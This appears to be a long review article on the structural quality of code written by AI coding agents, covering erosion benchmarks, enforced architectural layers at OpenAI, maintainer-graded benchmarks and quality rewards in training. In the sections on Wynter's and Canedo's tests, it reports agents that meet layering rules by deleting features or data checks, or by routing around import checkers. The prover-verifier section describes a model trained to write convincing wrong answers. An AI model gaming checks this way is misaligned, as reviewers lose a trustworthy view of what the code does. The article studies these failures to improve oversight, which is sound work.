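| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
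| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| GLM 5.1 | 9.7% | 40.3% | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 473 human repositories | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Erosion rose between the first and last checkpoints in 77% of runs, and verbosity in 75.5%. The average program went from 3.6 to 23.7 functions with a complexity of at least 10. A growing program usually gains some complicated functions, but its erosion doesn't have to rise, because erosion is a share of the total.

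In a problem called forge, which asks for a command-line tool to manage computing resources, Claude Opus 4.7 first wrote a 38-line main function with a complexity of 13. It used a standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which had a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options, and it never wrote a helper function that could have handled them all.

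The human repositories ranged from hobby projects to major frameworks, and their erosion averaged between 0.32 and 0.37 at every level of popularity. Agents' programs averaged 0.68 across all models and checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues also sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each repository's history. Erosion rose by about 0.005 between consecutive sampled commits, compared with 0.026 per checkpoint for agents.

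The gap in erosion is large, but the two sets of code aren't directly comparable. The human repositories contain different programs, many of which people have maintained for years. Two sampled commits may differ by a few lines or by several months of work, while each checkpoint requires a substantial new feature. A closer comparison would have people extend their own solutions to the same 36 problems.

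The differences between models are harder to explain. Erosion fell with each new GPT model in the table but rose slightly from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, even though the newer Opus models passed more core tests. Each model ran in its own company's coding tool, so the tool may account for some of the difference.

### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two other prompts with three GPT models. In the first, they told the agent to avoid oversized functions, heavy nesting and other common faults. GPT 5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 with this prompt, but the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT 5.3 Codex's erosion fell from 0.64 to 0.42, and its share of fully passed checkpoints did not fall. In the second prompt, they told the agent to plan before writing code. This reduced erosion less and lowered the share of fully passed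 checkpoints for all three models. Each checkpoint cost 3% to 25% more, depending on the model and prompt.

In most cases, the prompts made the initial code better but didn't slow its decline in quality. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code was cleaner at the end than at the beginning when it was given the first prompt.

Following structural rules can also make it harder to get the behaviour right. In *Constraint Decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build the server side of web applications, in 80 tasks that started from nothing and 20 that added a feature. They kept the required behaviour the same but varied the structural requirements, which included a particular architecture, a particular database, and an object-relational mapper (a library that translates between a program's objects and database tables). For capable combinations of model and tool, the share of checks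 passed was on average 30 percentage points lower with all the structural requirements than with none. For some weaker combinations, it fell close to zero.

Dente and colleagues traced the largest group of failures to errors in the code that handled data, such as incorrectly built database queries. Agents did well in Flask, a small web framework where programmers write out most connections explicitly, but worse in Django and FastAPI, which rely more on conventions. A team that prescribes an architecture for its agents should therefore expect to test the code's behaviour more thoroughly, at least for unfamiliar frameworks.

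### Measuring while the agent works

In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) sent the agent measurements while it worked. After every turn in which the agent changed code, a program listed the changed functions with a complexity above 6 and asked the agent to simplify them. In other runs, the agent got only a general reminder to write readable code, just as often, to test whether the reminder alone would help. They used 35 of the 36 SlopCodeBench problems and four models released later than those in the original study.

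| Model | Erosion with no messages | With reminders | With reminders and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.63 | 0.43 | below 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.71 | 0.53 | below 0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.43 | 0.05 | below 0.01 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.83 | 0.70 | below 0.01 |

(These are values at the final checkpoint. The first and last columns are approximate, because they come from average differences between groups of runs.)

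The reminders alone removed most of the erosion in Claude Haiku 5.5's code, which left little for the measurements to improve. For the other three models, a specific list of functions reduced erosion far more than general advice did. With reminders alone, the programs passed between 67% and 78% of the hidden tests, and adding the complexity measurements made no clear difference to that rate. These figures are shares of individual tests, so they can't be compared with the 14.8% of checkpoints at which GPT 5.5 passed every test. When the researchers also reported which changed lines the agent's own tests had missed, one of their analyses found a small loss of correctness.

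To check whether agents had just been splitting functions, the researchers recalculated erosion as though every function called from only one place were still part of the function that called it. For three of the models, only 8 to 18% of the improvement remained, so most of it had come from moving branches into new functions. However, the total number of branches had also fallen, by 14 to 21%. The researchers also read 20 of the largest improvements and judged that 17 had divided the code into named concepts that could be tested separately, which is the kind of split the measure is supposed to encourage.

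Sending only the report on untested lines increased erosion for three of the four models. An agent that responds to one measure can make another worse, so a team using such reports needs to track more than one.

### Evidence from real projects

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, looked for similar changes in public GitHub projects. They identified 806 projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, and dated each adoption from when the project first saved a Cursor configuration file. They compared these with 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor but used the same languages and had similar levels of activity before. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison projects from the change in the adopters over the same months, which removes trends that affect both groups, such as a general slowdown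 in open-source work.

Adopters added many more lines of code for the first two months, but then the gain disappeared. Warnings from a program that checks code without running it rose by 30% and complexity rose by 42%, and both increases lasted. The researchers measured complexity as the project's total cognitive complexity, a relative of cyclomatic complexity that gives extra weight to nested branches.

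A total like this rises whenever a project grows, even if the new code is no more complicated than the old. When He and colleagues accounted for codebase size, the increase in complexity was about 9%, and the effect on warnings was no longer significant. A maintainer of these projects would therefore mostly notice more code, with a smaller increase in complexity.

The configuration file shows that somebody tried Cursor but not how much of the code it wrote. The effects were stronger in projects where the people who edited that file also made at least 80% of the commits, which suggests that Cursor caused the effects. The data end in August 2025, so they describe much weaker agents than those of late 2026.

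Orlanski and colleagues found a smaller shift in human repositories. In the 321 that had enough commits both before and after January 2024, when AI assistance was becoming common, erosion rose by a median of just 0.014. The researchers did not identify which projects used AI, so the median may understate the effect in those that did.

Patel and colleagues cite several studies in which duplicated code became more common as AI assistants spread, including a 2025 report from GitClear, a company that sells code-analysis tools. The report is weak evidence, because GitClear benefits if customers worry about code quality, and duplication and AI use could have risen for different reasons.

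*AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026) looked beyond single functions for code smells, which are signs of poor design in code that may still work, such as two modules that each depend on the other. The researchers had five models solve 90 competitive-programming problems, then had MetaGPT, a system of several cooperating agents, build complete programs. The number of lines in a program predicted its design problems almost perfectly, which may partly be because a longer program has more places for a smell to occur. Programs that ran correctly were just as likely to have these problems as programs that failed. The paper also describes a "Modular Mirage", in which agents put code into separate files whose contents don't belong together. The models were already old when the study came out, so the mirage may be less common now.

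### Does erosion make the next change harder?

The evidence so far suggests that messy code usually doesn't make agents fail more often. In SlopCodeBench, the correlation between a program's erosion and the agent's pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.018, which is practically zero. The program's length was a better predictor, at −0.212, and longer programs also cost more to extend. In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, messy code also did not lower the pass rate, but it made the agent use more tokens.

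Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested the question more directly. They took sets of three successive changes from the histories of 50 Python projects and had agents make the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code for the earlier changes and once from the agent's own. The task and the tests were the same both times.

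Across 1,996 such pairs, agents succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own code. Bugs already in that code caused most of the drop. Two-thirds of the agent-written starting points failed tests from earlier changes, and the agents rarely fixed the failures. In one project, an agent wrote faulty code for splitting its input into lines, then reused it for the next task. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and had not already solved the new task.

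Patel and colleagues did find a disadvantage in agent-written code that passed the same tests as the human version, and they linked it mainly to differences in behaviour that the tests had missed. Structure may also matter, because agents lost an average of 8.2 points on refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), compared with 4.1 points on bug fixes. But there were only 70 refactoring tasks, and GPT-5 did slightly better on the agent-written code.

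All of these experiments are short. Half of the developers' changes in Pan and colleagues' study were 17 lines or fewer, and no sequence had more than three changes. Chapados and colleagues expect structure to matter more in programs of millions of lines, but say existing benchmarks are too small to show it. For now, there is better evidence that agents keep working well when every failing test is fixed before the next task than when erosion is reduced.

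### Newer models

The GPT models in SlopCodeBench eroded their code less with each new version, and Lyu and colleagues similarly found that GPT-6.1 Sol divided its programs into more files than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But newer models still erode code. Without reminders or measurements, all four models in the study by Chapados and colleagues ended with more erosion than the average human repository, and GPT-6 Luna ended with more than any model's average in the original SlopCodeBench study. None of the four was among the strongest models available, and they all ran in a different coding tool from the one used in the original study.

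There are few results for the strongest models. In October 2026, Snorkel AI's public *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard still listed no model newer than GPT 5.5. Snorkel AI also publishes results for a benchmark of how well agents design libraries for other agents to use, which depends more directly on good interfaces. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 48.9% of the time, so even recent models often fail at this kind of design.

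### What the scores miss

None of these experiments asked people to read or change the agents' code. Patel and colleagues considered doing so, but they would have had to recruit many developers. The study by He and colleagues comes closest to measuring the effect on people. It found that projects with rising complexity later added less code, though many of those developers were using agents too. The FrontierCode benchmark is closer to human judgment because it grades whether a project's maintainers would accept a change.

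Erosion may be a poor measure of how hard code is for people to understand. A function that compares the user's command with 30 possible names and calls a different function for each has a complexity of 31, but a reader can understand it in a minute. Four short functions that all change the same variable have no erosion, but a reader may need an afternoon to work out how they affect one another.

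Measures of structure can also disagree. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compared two program architectures using eleven structural measures, and reports that SlopCodeBench's erosion score gave the opposite result. It also found that prompt wording affected one architecture's structure more than the other's, so a prompt that keeps one project well structured may do little for another.

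The main limitation of erosion is that it measures only what is inside functions, not the connections between them. Carlini's compiler had its rules for integers scattered across several stages, and splitting up every long function would not have brought them together. Reminders, complexity limits and periodic cleanup by agents can keep each function short. To keep the parts of a program separate, a team also has to list which parts may use which others and check every change against that list.

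## A million-line codebase with enforced layers at OpenAI

A team at OpenAI kept such a list and used programs to check its code against the list. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes five months of work on a product for which the engineers wrote only prompts and the coding agent Codex wrote everything else, including the tests, the documentation and the programs that check the code.

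The team made its first commit to an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, and the team, which had grown from three engineers to seven, had merged about 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product, a desktop app that runs agents for office work. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long. The million lines include documentation. In *How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI, with Ryan Lopopolo*, Aakash quotes a later figure of about 250,000 lines of Markdown, the plain-text format the team uses for documents and prompts.

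Each engineer merged about 3.5 pull requests a day, and the average pull request added nearly 700 lines. At 500 lines an hour, reading one engineer's daily output would take almost five hours. The team made human review optional and had other agents do most of the reviewing.

### Six ordered layers

The product consists of business domains, such as app settings, each with the same six layers. Dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. Lopopolo names the layers but doesn't define them, so the table shows how they might work in a made-up billing domain, assuming each layer may use any earlier one.

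| Layer | In a billing domain | May import from |
|---|---|---|
| Types | What an invoice contains | Nothing |
| Config | Tax rates | Types |
| Repo | Loading and saving invoices | Types, Config |
| Service | Working out discounts | Types, Config, Repo |
| Runtime | Sending invoices every month | All of the above |
| UI | The invoice screen | All of the above |

Six layers could import from one another in 6 × 5 = 30 ways, and the order allows 15 of them. The order also rules out circular dependencies between layers, which Bun's agents had to fix after their port. An engineer who changes the discount calculation knows that no code in Types, Config or Repo can call it.

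Every domain also needs certain common services, such as login checks, usage logs, connections to other systems and switches that turn features on or off. Domains get all of these through a single interface called Providers.

Lopopolo told Aakash that modules connect only through interfaces, hide their inner workings, and come with realistic fakes for use in other modules' tests. This is close to Parnas's information hiding. A product manager used the system to build a feature that let users teach the app about their work. The engineers saw a demo within a week, without having discussed the work with the manager, and customers had the feature the week after. Earlier, the team's designer had used an agent to build a task scheduler before the team had finished writing its rules. Part of the scheduler ended up in the code for the screen, and the team threw the scheduler out. Lopopolo attributes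 the difference to the structure, though the two features also differed in difficulty.

### How a linter steers the agent

A linter, a program that checks source code without running it, enforces the order of the layers. Suppose an agent working on the billing domain writes this:

```typescript
// billing/repo/invoices.ts
import { discount } from "../service/discounts";

export function loadTotal(id: string) {
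  const invoice = db.read(id);
  return invoice.total - discount(invoice);
}
```

The linter can find the mistake from the file paths alone. The file is in Repo, the third layer, and it imports from Service, the fourth. An ordinary linter would report a forbidden import and stop there. Lopopolo's team writes its error messages as instructions to the agent, so the output might be:

```
billing/repo/invoices.ts, line 2: repo may not import service.
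Allowed here: types, config, repo.
To fix: keep only loading and saving in repo. Move the code
that needs discounts.ts into service, which may import repo.
Do not remove the feature or copy discounts.ts into repo.
```

The agent reads this like any other command output. It changes the function to return the stored invoice, subtracts the discount in a new Service function, and runs the linter again. The team also has structural tests, which check the organisation of the code instead of its output. Other teams do something similar. For example, the agent-built system in *Position* (2026) blocks changes that fail tests on its dependency graph.

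The team first put all its guidance in one long instruction file. The file crowded out the task and the code, went out of date, and was hard to check automatically. They replaced it with about 100 lines that point to other documents. AI Engineer (2026), summarising a talk by Lopopolo, adds that an agent on a long task may lose its early instructions as older text drops out of its context. A lint error, by contrast, appears when the agent breaks a rule, and the agent must deal with the error before it can finish.

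Agents also wrote the linters. Lopopolo doesn't say whether an agent may change a linter rule that blocks its code, or who would notice if it did.

### Data, file sizes and cleanup

Other rules apply inside the layers. Code must check the shape of any data that enters from outside, so that agents don't build on guesses. The agent chooses how to do the check. Suppose a payment service sends a price as the text "12.50" and an agent assumes it is a number. In JavaScript, adding a delivery charge of 5 then produces the text "12.505". If the code converts or rejects the price when it arrives, later code can rely on having a number.

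The team also limits file size, though an agent can meet that limit by splitting a file at an arbitrary point, and can meet a limit on complexity in the same way. Some rules are matters of taste. The designer disliked straight quotation marks, so the build now fails if any user-facing text contains one.

Agents also copy whatever patterns they find in the code, including bad ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up by hand, but they couldn't keep up. They then wrote down "golden principles", such as using a shared function instead of writing a new one for each case. Background agents now regularly scan for code that breaks these principles, update a quality grade for each domain and layer, and open small pull requests with repairs. According to Lopopolo, people can review most of these repairs in under a minute.

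Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) reports that an engineer gave each proposed repair a thumbs up or down, and the agents used this feedback in their next round. The OpenAI team has not published the quality grades or any measure such as structural erosion, so outsiders can't tell whether the cleanup keeps up with the decline in code quality.

### Legible to agents or to people

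Lopopolo requires the code to be correct, maintainable and "legible to future agent runs". He accepts that it won't always match the style people prefer.

Structure designed for agents probably also helps people. Like a new employee, an agent begins each task knowing nothing about the project and can hold only part of it in its context. Both benefit if every domain has the same layout and if the reasons for decisions are in the repository instead of in chat messages. Human teams often neglect this. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study of 395 developers in which architecture documents were mostly incomplete, informal and outdated, and few teams checked their code against them.

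Tessl also reports that new engineers made the team faster within two weeks. But the new engineers did all their work through Codex, which already had the team's accumulated instructions, so this doesn't show that they could understand the code themselves.

But in Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said he had very often lost track of the actual state of the code. A colleague once replaced the connection that let Codex control the app with a completely different program, and Lopopolo kept using it without knowing it had changed. The team met for 45 minutes every day to share what had changed. By January each engineer was merging five to ten pull requests a day, which gave the team of seven 35 to 70 changes a day to keep up with.

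Some choices that suit agents make the code harder for people to read. The repository has about 500 packages, far more than seven people would normally create, because each engineer directs many agents and the team wants to keep the agents out of one another's way. An agent can search 500 packages in seconds. The team also had agents rewrite small public libraries, so a new engineer who knows the public version has to learn another one. After an engineer and Codex spent an afternoon building a tool to display performance records, Lopopolo concluded that the tool was unnecessary because Codex could have read the records and given the answer.

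An engineer can use the layers to work out where to look for a fault and which parts can't be calling the faulty code. But people who no longer read the code still have to ask an agent what it does or figure it out from scratch. Nobody has reported asking an outside engineer to repair this product without an agent's help, which would be the most direct test.

Lopopolo compares his role to leading a 500-person organisation, where a manager reads samples of the code and looks for signs that a team is struggling. *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* calls this being "on the loop", which means improving the rules and checks instead of inspecting each result. People still decide when to release the product, and a person must first approve a basic test of the app. According to Tessl, Lopopolo spends about 30% of his time on difficult restructuring and new product ideas. He told Latent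 Space that he wants to work on the deepest restructuring, where nobody yet knows what the interfaces should be. People still help decide where to put the boundaries that the linter enforces.

### Criticism and later reports

Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a memo on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, found the approach plausible but noted that all the measures concerned internal quality, with no account of how the team verified that the product did what it should. That criticism is slightly too strong, since Lopopolo describes agents that operate the app, reproduce reported bugs and record videos of the fixes. But he gives no defect rates, and an agent that has misunderstood a feature can record a convincing video of the wrong behaviour.

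Böckeler also pointed out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code, and asked for concrete examples of the rules. She doubted that older projects could adopt the method easily, because a new linter might produce more warnings than anyone could handle. Lopopolo does not claim that the method would work on older projects, and told Latent Space that his results came from a project started from scratch.

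Horthy (2026), in *Why Software Factories Fail*, argues that checks around a model can't make up for training that never rewarded maintainable code. In July 2025 his company, HumanLayer, tried working without reading the code its agents wrote. Eventually the agents hit a fault they couldn't fix, and an engineer had to investigate months of unfamiliar code while customers waited. This was one company using much weaker models than today's, and Horthy says he can't prove the wider claim.

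The team never built the same product without layers for comparison, and it moved from GPT-5 to much stronger models during the project. When GPT-5.2 arrived, output rose with no other work on the repository. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) concludes that Böckeler's analysis of the project and a similar practitioner's account lack the detail needed to estimate an effect.

Tessl's figures for output should show a fourfold rise, not a 20-fold one. Tessl reports a rise from 3.5 to 70 pull requests per engineer per week, but the original post gives 3.5 per day, and only that rate fits 1,500 pull requests in five months. On a five-day week, the rise is therefore from 17.5 to 70 per week.

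### Tests of enforced architecture

The closest test of the linter's role comes from Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*. Wynter planted 31 rule violations in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects and had Claude models repair them. In one condition the agent reviewed the change without help. In the other, a checker gave it the location of each violation and the goal of the repair, much as Lopopolo's error messages do. Nine of the pull requests broke only architecture rules, such as a ban on importing web code into the data layer or a requirement to include a test. Each model tried these nine five times:

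| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 of 45 | 35 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13 of 45 | 45 of 45 |

Over all 25 pull requests, every model still gained more than 40 percentage points when Wynter also required the repaired code to compile. (Wynter's company sells the checker, and the agents without it often had to guess what the rules were.)

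The most capable model, Fable, did worse than the middle one on its own because in 24 of its 45 attempts it removed the violation by deleting the new feature. The checker also reported deleted files, and when Wynter turned that report off, Fable's deletions across all the pull requests rose from none to 17 in 125 runs. Some agents satisfied a layering rule in a way the report missed, by leaving the file in place but deleting the data check inside it that needed the forbidden import. A team that enforces layers therefore also needs tests that fail when a feature disappears.

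Wynter's experiment shows that agents can follow a rule once a program points out the violation, but not that following the rule makes later work easier. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* comes closer to testing this, with agents making 60 successive changes to the same web service in two frameworks. In Spring, where an agent can keep adding rules to one function, about 34% of all changes landed in a single file. In OfficeFloor, where each rule becomes a separate function, the figure was about 11%, with no instructions about structure. But the OfficeFloor version gained more complexity, and the more concentrated Spring code did better on all the measures of comprehension, cost and time. This result goes against the interest of the paper's author, who works for OfficeFloor.

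Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, had agents build a task-management program with five services that could communicate only by posting events to a shared channel. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly followed this design when told about it. In three further runs, given only the list of features, it built all of them but never created the channel. So a capable agent can produce a working program without creating the boundaries a team would want. However, Dente and colleagues found that prescribing an architecture can make the program less likely to work.

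### What import rules miss

An import rule controls which files may import which others, so it can't detect a wrong assumption about the domain. Suppose the billing team's Types layer allows only one customer per invoice, and a client later wants to split an invoice between two departments. All six layers may depend on the one-customer assumption, and the linter would flag none of them.

Parts can also affect each other through shared data, even if neither imports the other. For example, billing code might mark an account as "paused" in a database table. If the code that sends emails reads the same table and treats every status except "active" as cancelled, customers who pause their accounts will receive a farewell message. Canedo's three programs without a prescribed design kept their data in a shared store, and the import checker found no violations in them.

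A series of permitted calls can also produce the wrong behaviour. Suppose Runtime calls Service to issue a refund, and tries up to three times if it gets no reply. Service does the same when it calls the payment company. Each retry is sensible on its own, but together they can send the payment company 3 × 3 = 9 requests. If the company carries out each request but replies too late, the customer could receive nine refunds.

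Agents can break the intent of a rule in similar ways. In 11 of Canedo's 90 trials with a prescribed design, the import checker found nothing wrong, but a language model acting as judge gave the program a low score on how well it followed the rules. Some programs routed calls between services through a part that was allowed to contact both. Others passed one service to another at run time, which needs no import. Checkers can also miss ordinary dependencies. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a benchmark in which ten checkers reported an average of 77% of the dependencies in test code.

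Reviewing agents can cover part of this gap. *ContextCov* (2026) uses a dependency graph to enforce layers and a language model to warn about rules that depend on the code's purpose. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) found that the best models were more than 90% accurate across 109 open-source projects. The models did well when a decision was explicit and visible in the code, but struggled with unstated intentions and with interactions between several modules. The repeated refund is an interaction of this kind, and to catch it reliably the team would need a contract for each part specifying how often that part may send a request.

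## Grading and training models to write code reviewers accept

Import rules and reviewing agents act on code that a model has already written. Developers could also try to change what the model writes by including a reviewer's judgment in its training score. Training usually rewards passing tests, but a project's maintainers would reject a lot of code that passes.

### Changes that pass the tests but not the maintainers

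SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system had scored 97% by September 2026, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish between the best models any more. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied how much the tests miss.

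METR paid four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 pull requests from AI agents, most of which had passed the tests. The pull requests covered 95 issues and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether to merge each one without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%.

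Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Some rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the issue. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

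The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, as human contributors usually can, so METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of producing acceptable code. On the other hand, the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests. They approved only 68% of the changes that their own projects had accepted, so a single human verdict is a noisy way to score code.

### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, replaced the single verdict with written criteria. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers built from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The criteria cover six aspects of a change:

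| Aspect | How the benchmark checks it |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Runs hidden tests, which a language model can first adapt to the agent's choice of names |
| Effects on existing features | Runs a command that must finish without an error |
| Build, lint and style | Runs the project's own checks |
| The agent's tests | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Limits which files and how many lines the agent may change |
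| Code quality | Has a language model judge the change against the maintainer's instructions |

The fourth check works because a test that passes on the unrepaired code can't have detected the problem.

Maintainers label a criterion a blocker if they would refuse any change that fails it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

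One task comes from a C++ project that printed warnings from many places in its code. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to the standard error stream, and then use it everywhere. Here are two ways to print a warning of two lines, with made-up text:

```cpp
// Accepted
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n"
              << "Few users need this option.\n";

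// Rejected
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n";
std::cerr     << "Few users need this option.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently chose the second form. Both forms print the same text, so testing the output can't distinguish them. But if a maintainer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the second form will send half the message to the file and half to the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker because the function was supposed to hide the decision about where warnings go, in Parnas's sense, and the second form depends on that decision.

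Each author tested the criteria for weaknesses by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution and by writing a good solution that differed from the expected one. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, an older benchmark. They don't report how often maintainers who read the graded changes would agree with the scores. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results, since it ranks its own model on the benchmark.

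The scores depend heavily on the version and on the set of tasks:

| Version | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, June 2026 | 50 hardest | 13.4% | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Launch, June 2026 | All 150 | 51.8% | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 1.1 | All 150 | 59.6% | Claude Fable 5, 64.9% |
| 2.0, November 2026 | – | – | Claude Fable 5.2, 49.1% |

The figures for version 1.1 come from Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin*. The last figure is the best in Anthropic's comparison and comes from the company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

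Scores from different versions are not comparable, so the table's 13.4% and 49.1% can't be read as a rise. Opus 4.8 scored almost eight points higher on version 1.1 than on the launch version. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives zero to agents that look up the solution online. That rule could only lower scores, so something else must have changed too. Progress is easier to see within one version. Soon after the launch, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3%, against 13.4% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

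FrontierCode mostly tests whether a change fits into a structure people have already built. Its tasks are difficult because the criteria are strict, and the changes are fairly small, so a high score is weaker evidence that a model would choose good boundaries for a new program.

### From a grade to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely. One common method, GRPO, calculates

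advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

and reinforces the attempts with a positive advantage. The reward can be any number, so a FrontierCode score would work in principle. But if every attempt fails a blocker, they all score zero, and the model has nothing to learn from. Writing the criteria is also expensive. At 40 hours each, 150 tasks take 6,000 hours, and a large training run needs far more tasks than that.

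An agent can instead study a project and write the checklist, which takes fewer resources. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports that such checklists caught unnecessary edits and overlooked edge cases in changes that passed the tests. Smaller models could also learn to write these checklists.

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, used existing code-checking programs instead. Their tool looks for problems such as excessive branching, unused code and security holes, and adds up weights from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical fault. If the total is W, then

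quality = 1 / (1 + W)

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality

where format measures whether the answer is a single well-formed block of code, and correctness is the share of tests passed.

The researchers trained three small models on 200 Python problems, with and without the quality term. All three produced higher-quality code by this measure when trained with it. For one model, reviewers also compared pairs of solutions without being told their origin, and preferred the one from quality training in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. Correctness rose for two of the models but fell from 0.305 to 0.217 for the smallest.

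The formula may explain that fall. A program that passes every test but has one medium fault (weight 2.5) and one low fault (weight 1) has a quality of 1/4.5, or 0.22, and gets a reward of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.11 = 0.61. A program with no faults that fails every test gets 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.7. FrontierCode avoids this by giving zero to any change that fails a blocker.

Two companies have described using similar rewards to train commercial models. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists rewards for coding style and communication. During training, the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments and sometimes stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor says it occasionally adds rewards to deal with such behaviour.

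Cursor also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, because doing so can magnify tiny differences in reward. If four attempts earn 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, dividing by the small standard deviation gives the last attempt an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had earned 0. When rewards include style, the division can therefore punish a trivial flaw as heavily as complete failure.

Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes penalties for complexity, duplicated logic, unused code and departures from the conventions of the surrounding project. Cosine graded each change inside a reconstruction of the whole codebase, because a function can look perfect on its own but duplicate one elsewhere in it. The resulting model scored 5.6 percentage points higher than its base model on the Slop-Bench test. Cosine calls this a 28% improvement, which implies a rise from about 20% to 26%. These are the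 developer's own results, and they don't separate the effects of the four penalties.

A grader that is good at choosing the best solution may still be a poor source of rewards, as *SWE-RM* (2025) found with two graders that were almost equally good at choosing. Suppose only the first of four attempts is correct. One grader scores them 0.95, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.95, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Both choose the correct attempt, but training with the second grader would also reinforce the wrong attempt that scored 0.9, because that score is above the average of 0.51.

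Kadam reviewed 628 studies of methods for improving AI-written code and found that only 70 had measured any aspect of quality other than the one they targeted. Kadam then compared 66 of the methods with the simple alternative of generating several solutions and keeping the one that a code-checking program ranks highest. Only one method clearly beat this alternative on its own main target, about as many as chance would produce. In a smaller comparison on several models, training beat the alternative only on the number of issues that the methods' own checking programs counted.

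### Training for solutions that a weaker reader can check

An earlier OpenAI experiment rewarded a model for being easy to check, without defining what easy-to-check writing looks like. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used school mathematics problems with known answers. When they first trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions grew longer, because it solved each problem in several ways, and the solutions eventually became almost unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised ones.

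The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the computing power. Each round had two phases:

1. The verifier learned to predict which solutions were correct, using a mixture of right and wrong ones from earlier rounds.
2. The prover wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it had to be right and convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it had to be wrong and convince the verifier.

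Let s be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch. If s was positive, the prover's reward was s when the solution suited its role and −s when it did not. If s was zero or negative, the reward was −1 in either role.

The sneaky solutions from one round became training examples for the next verifier, so a trick that had worked once was likely to fail later. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution gave 5 × 9 as 36. A later one had correct arithmetic but made Shawna five times Aliya's age, which a hurried reader could easily miss.

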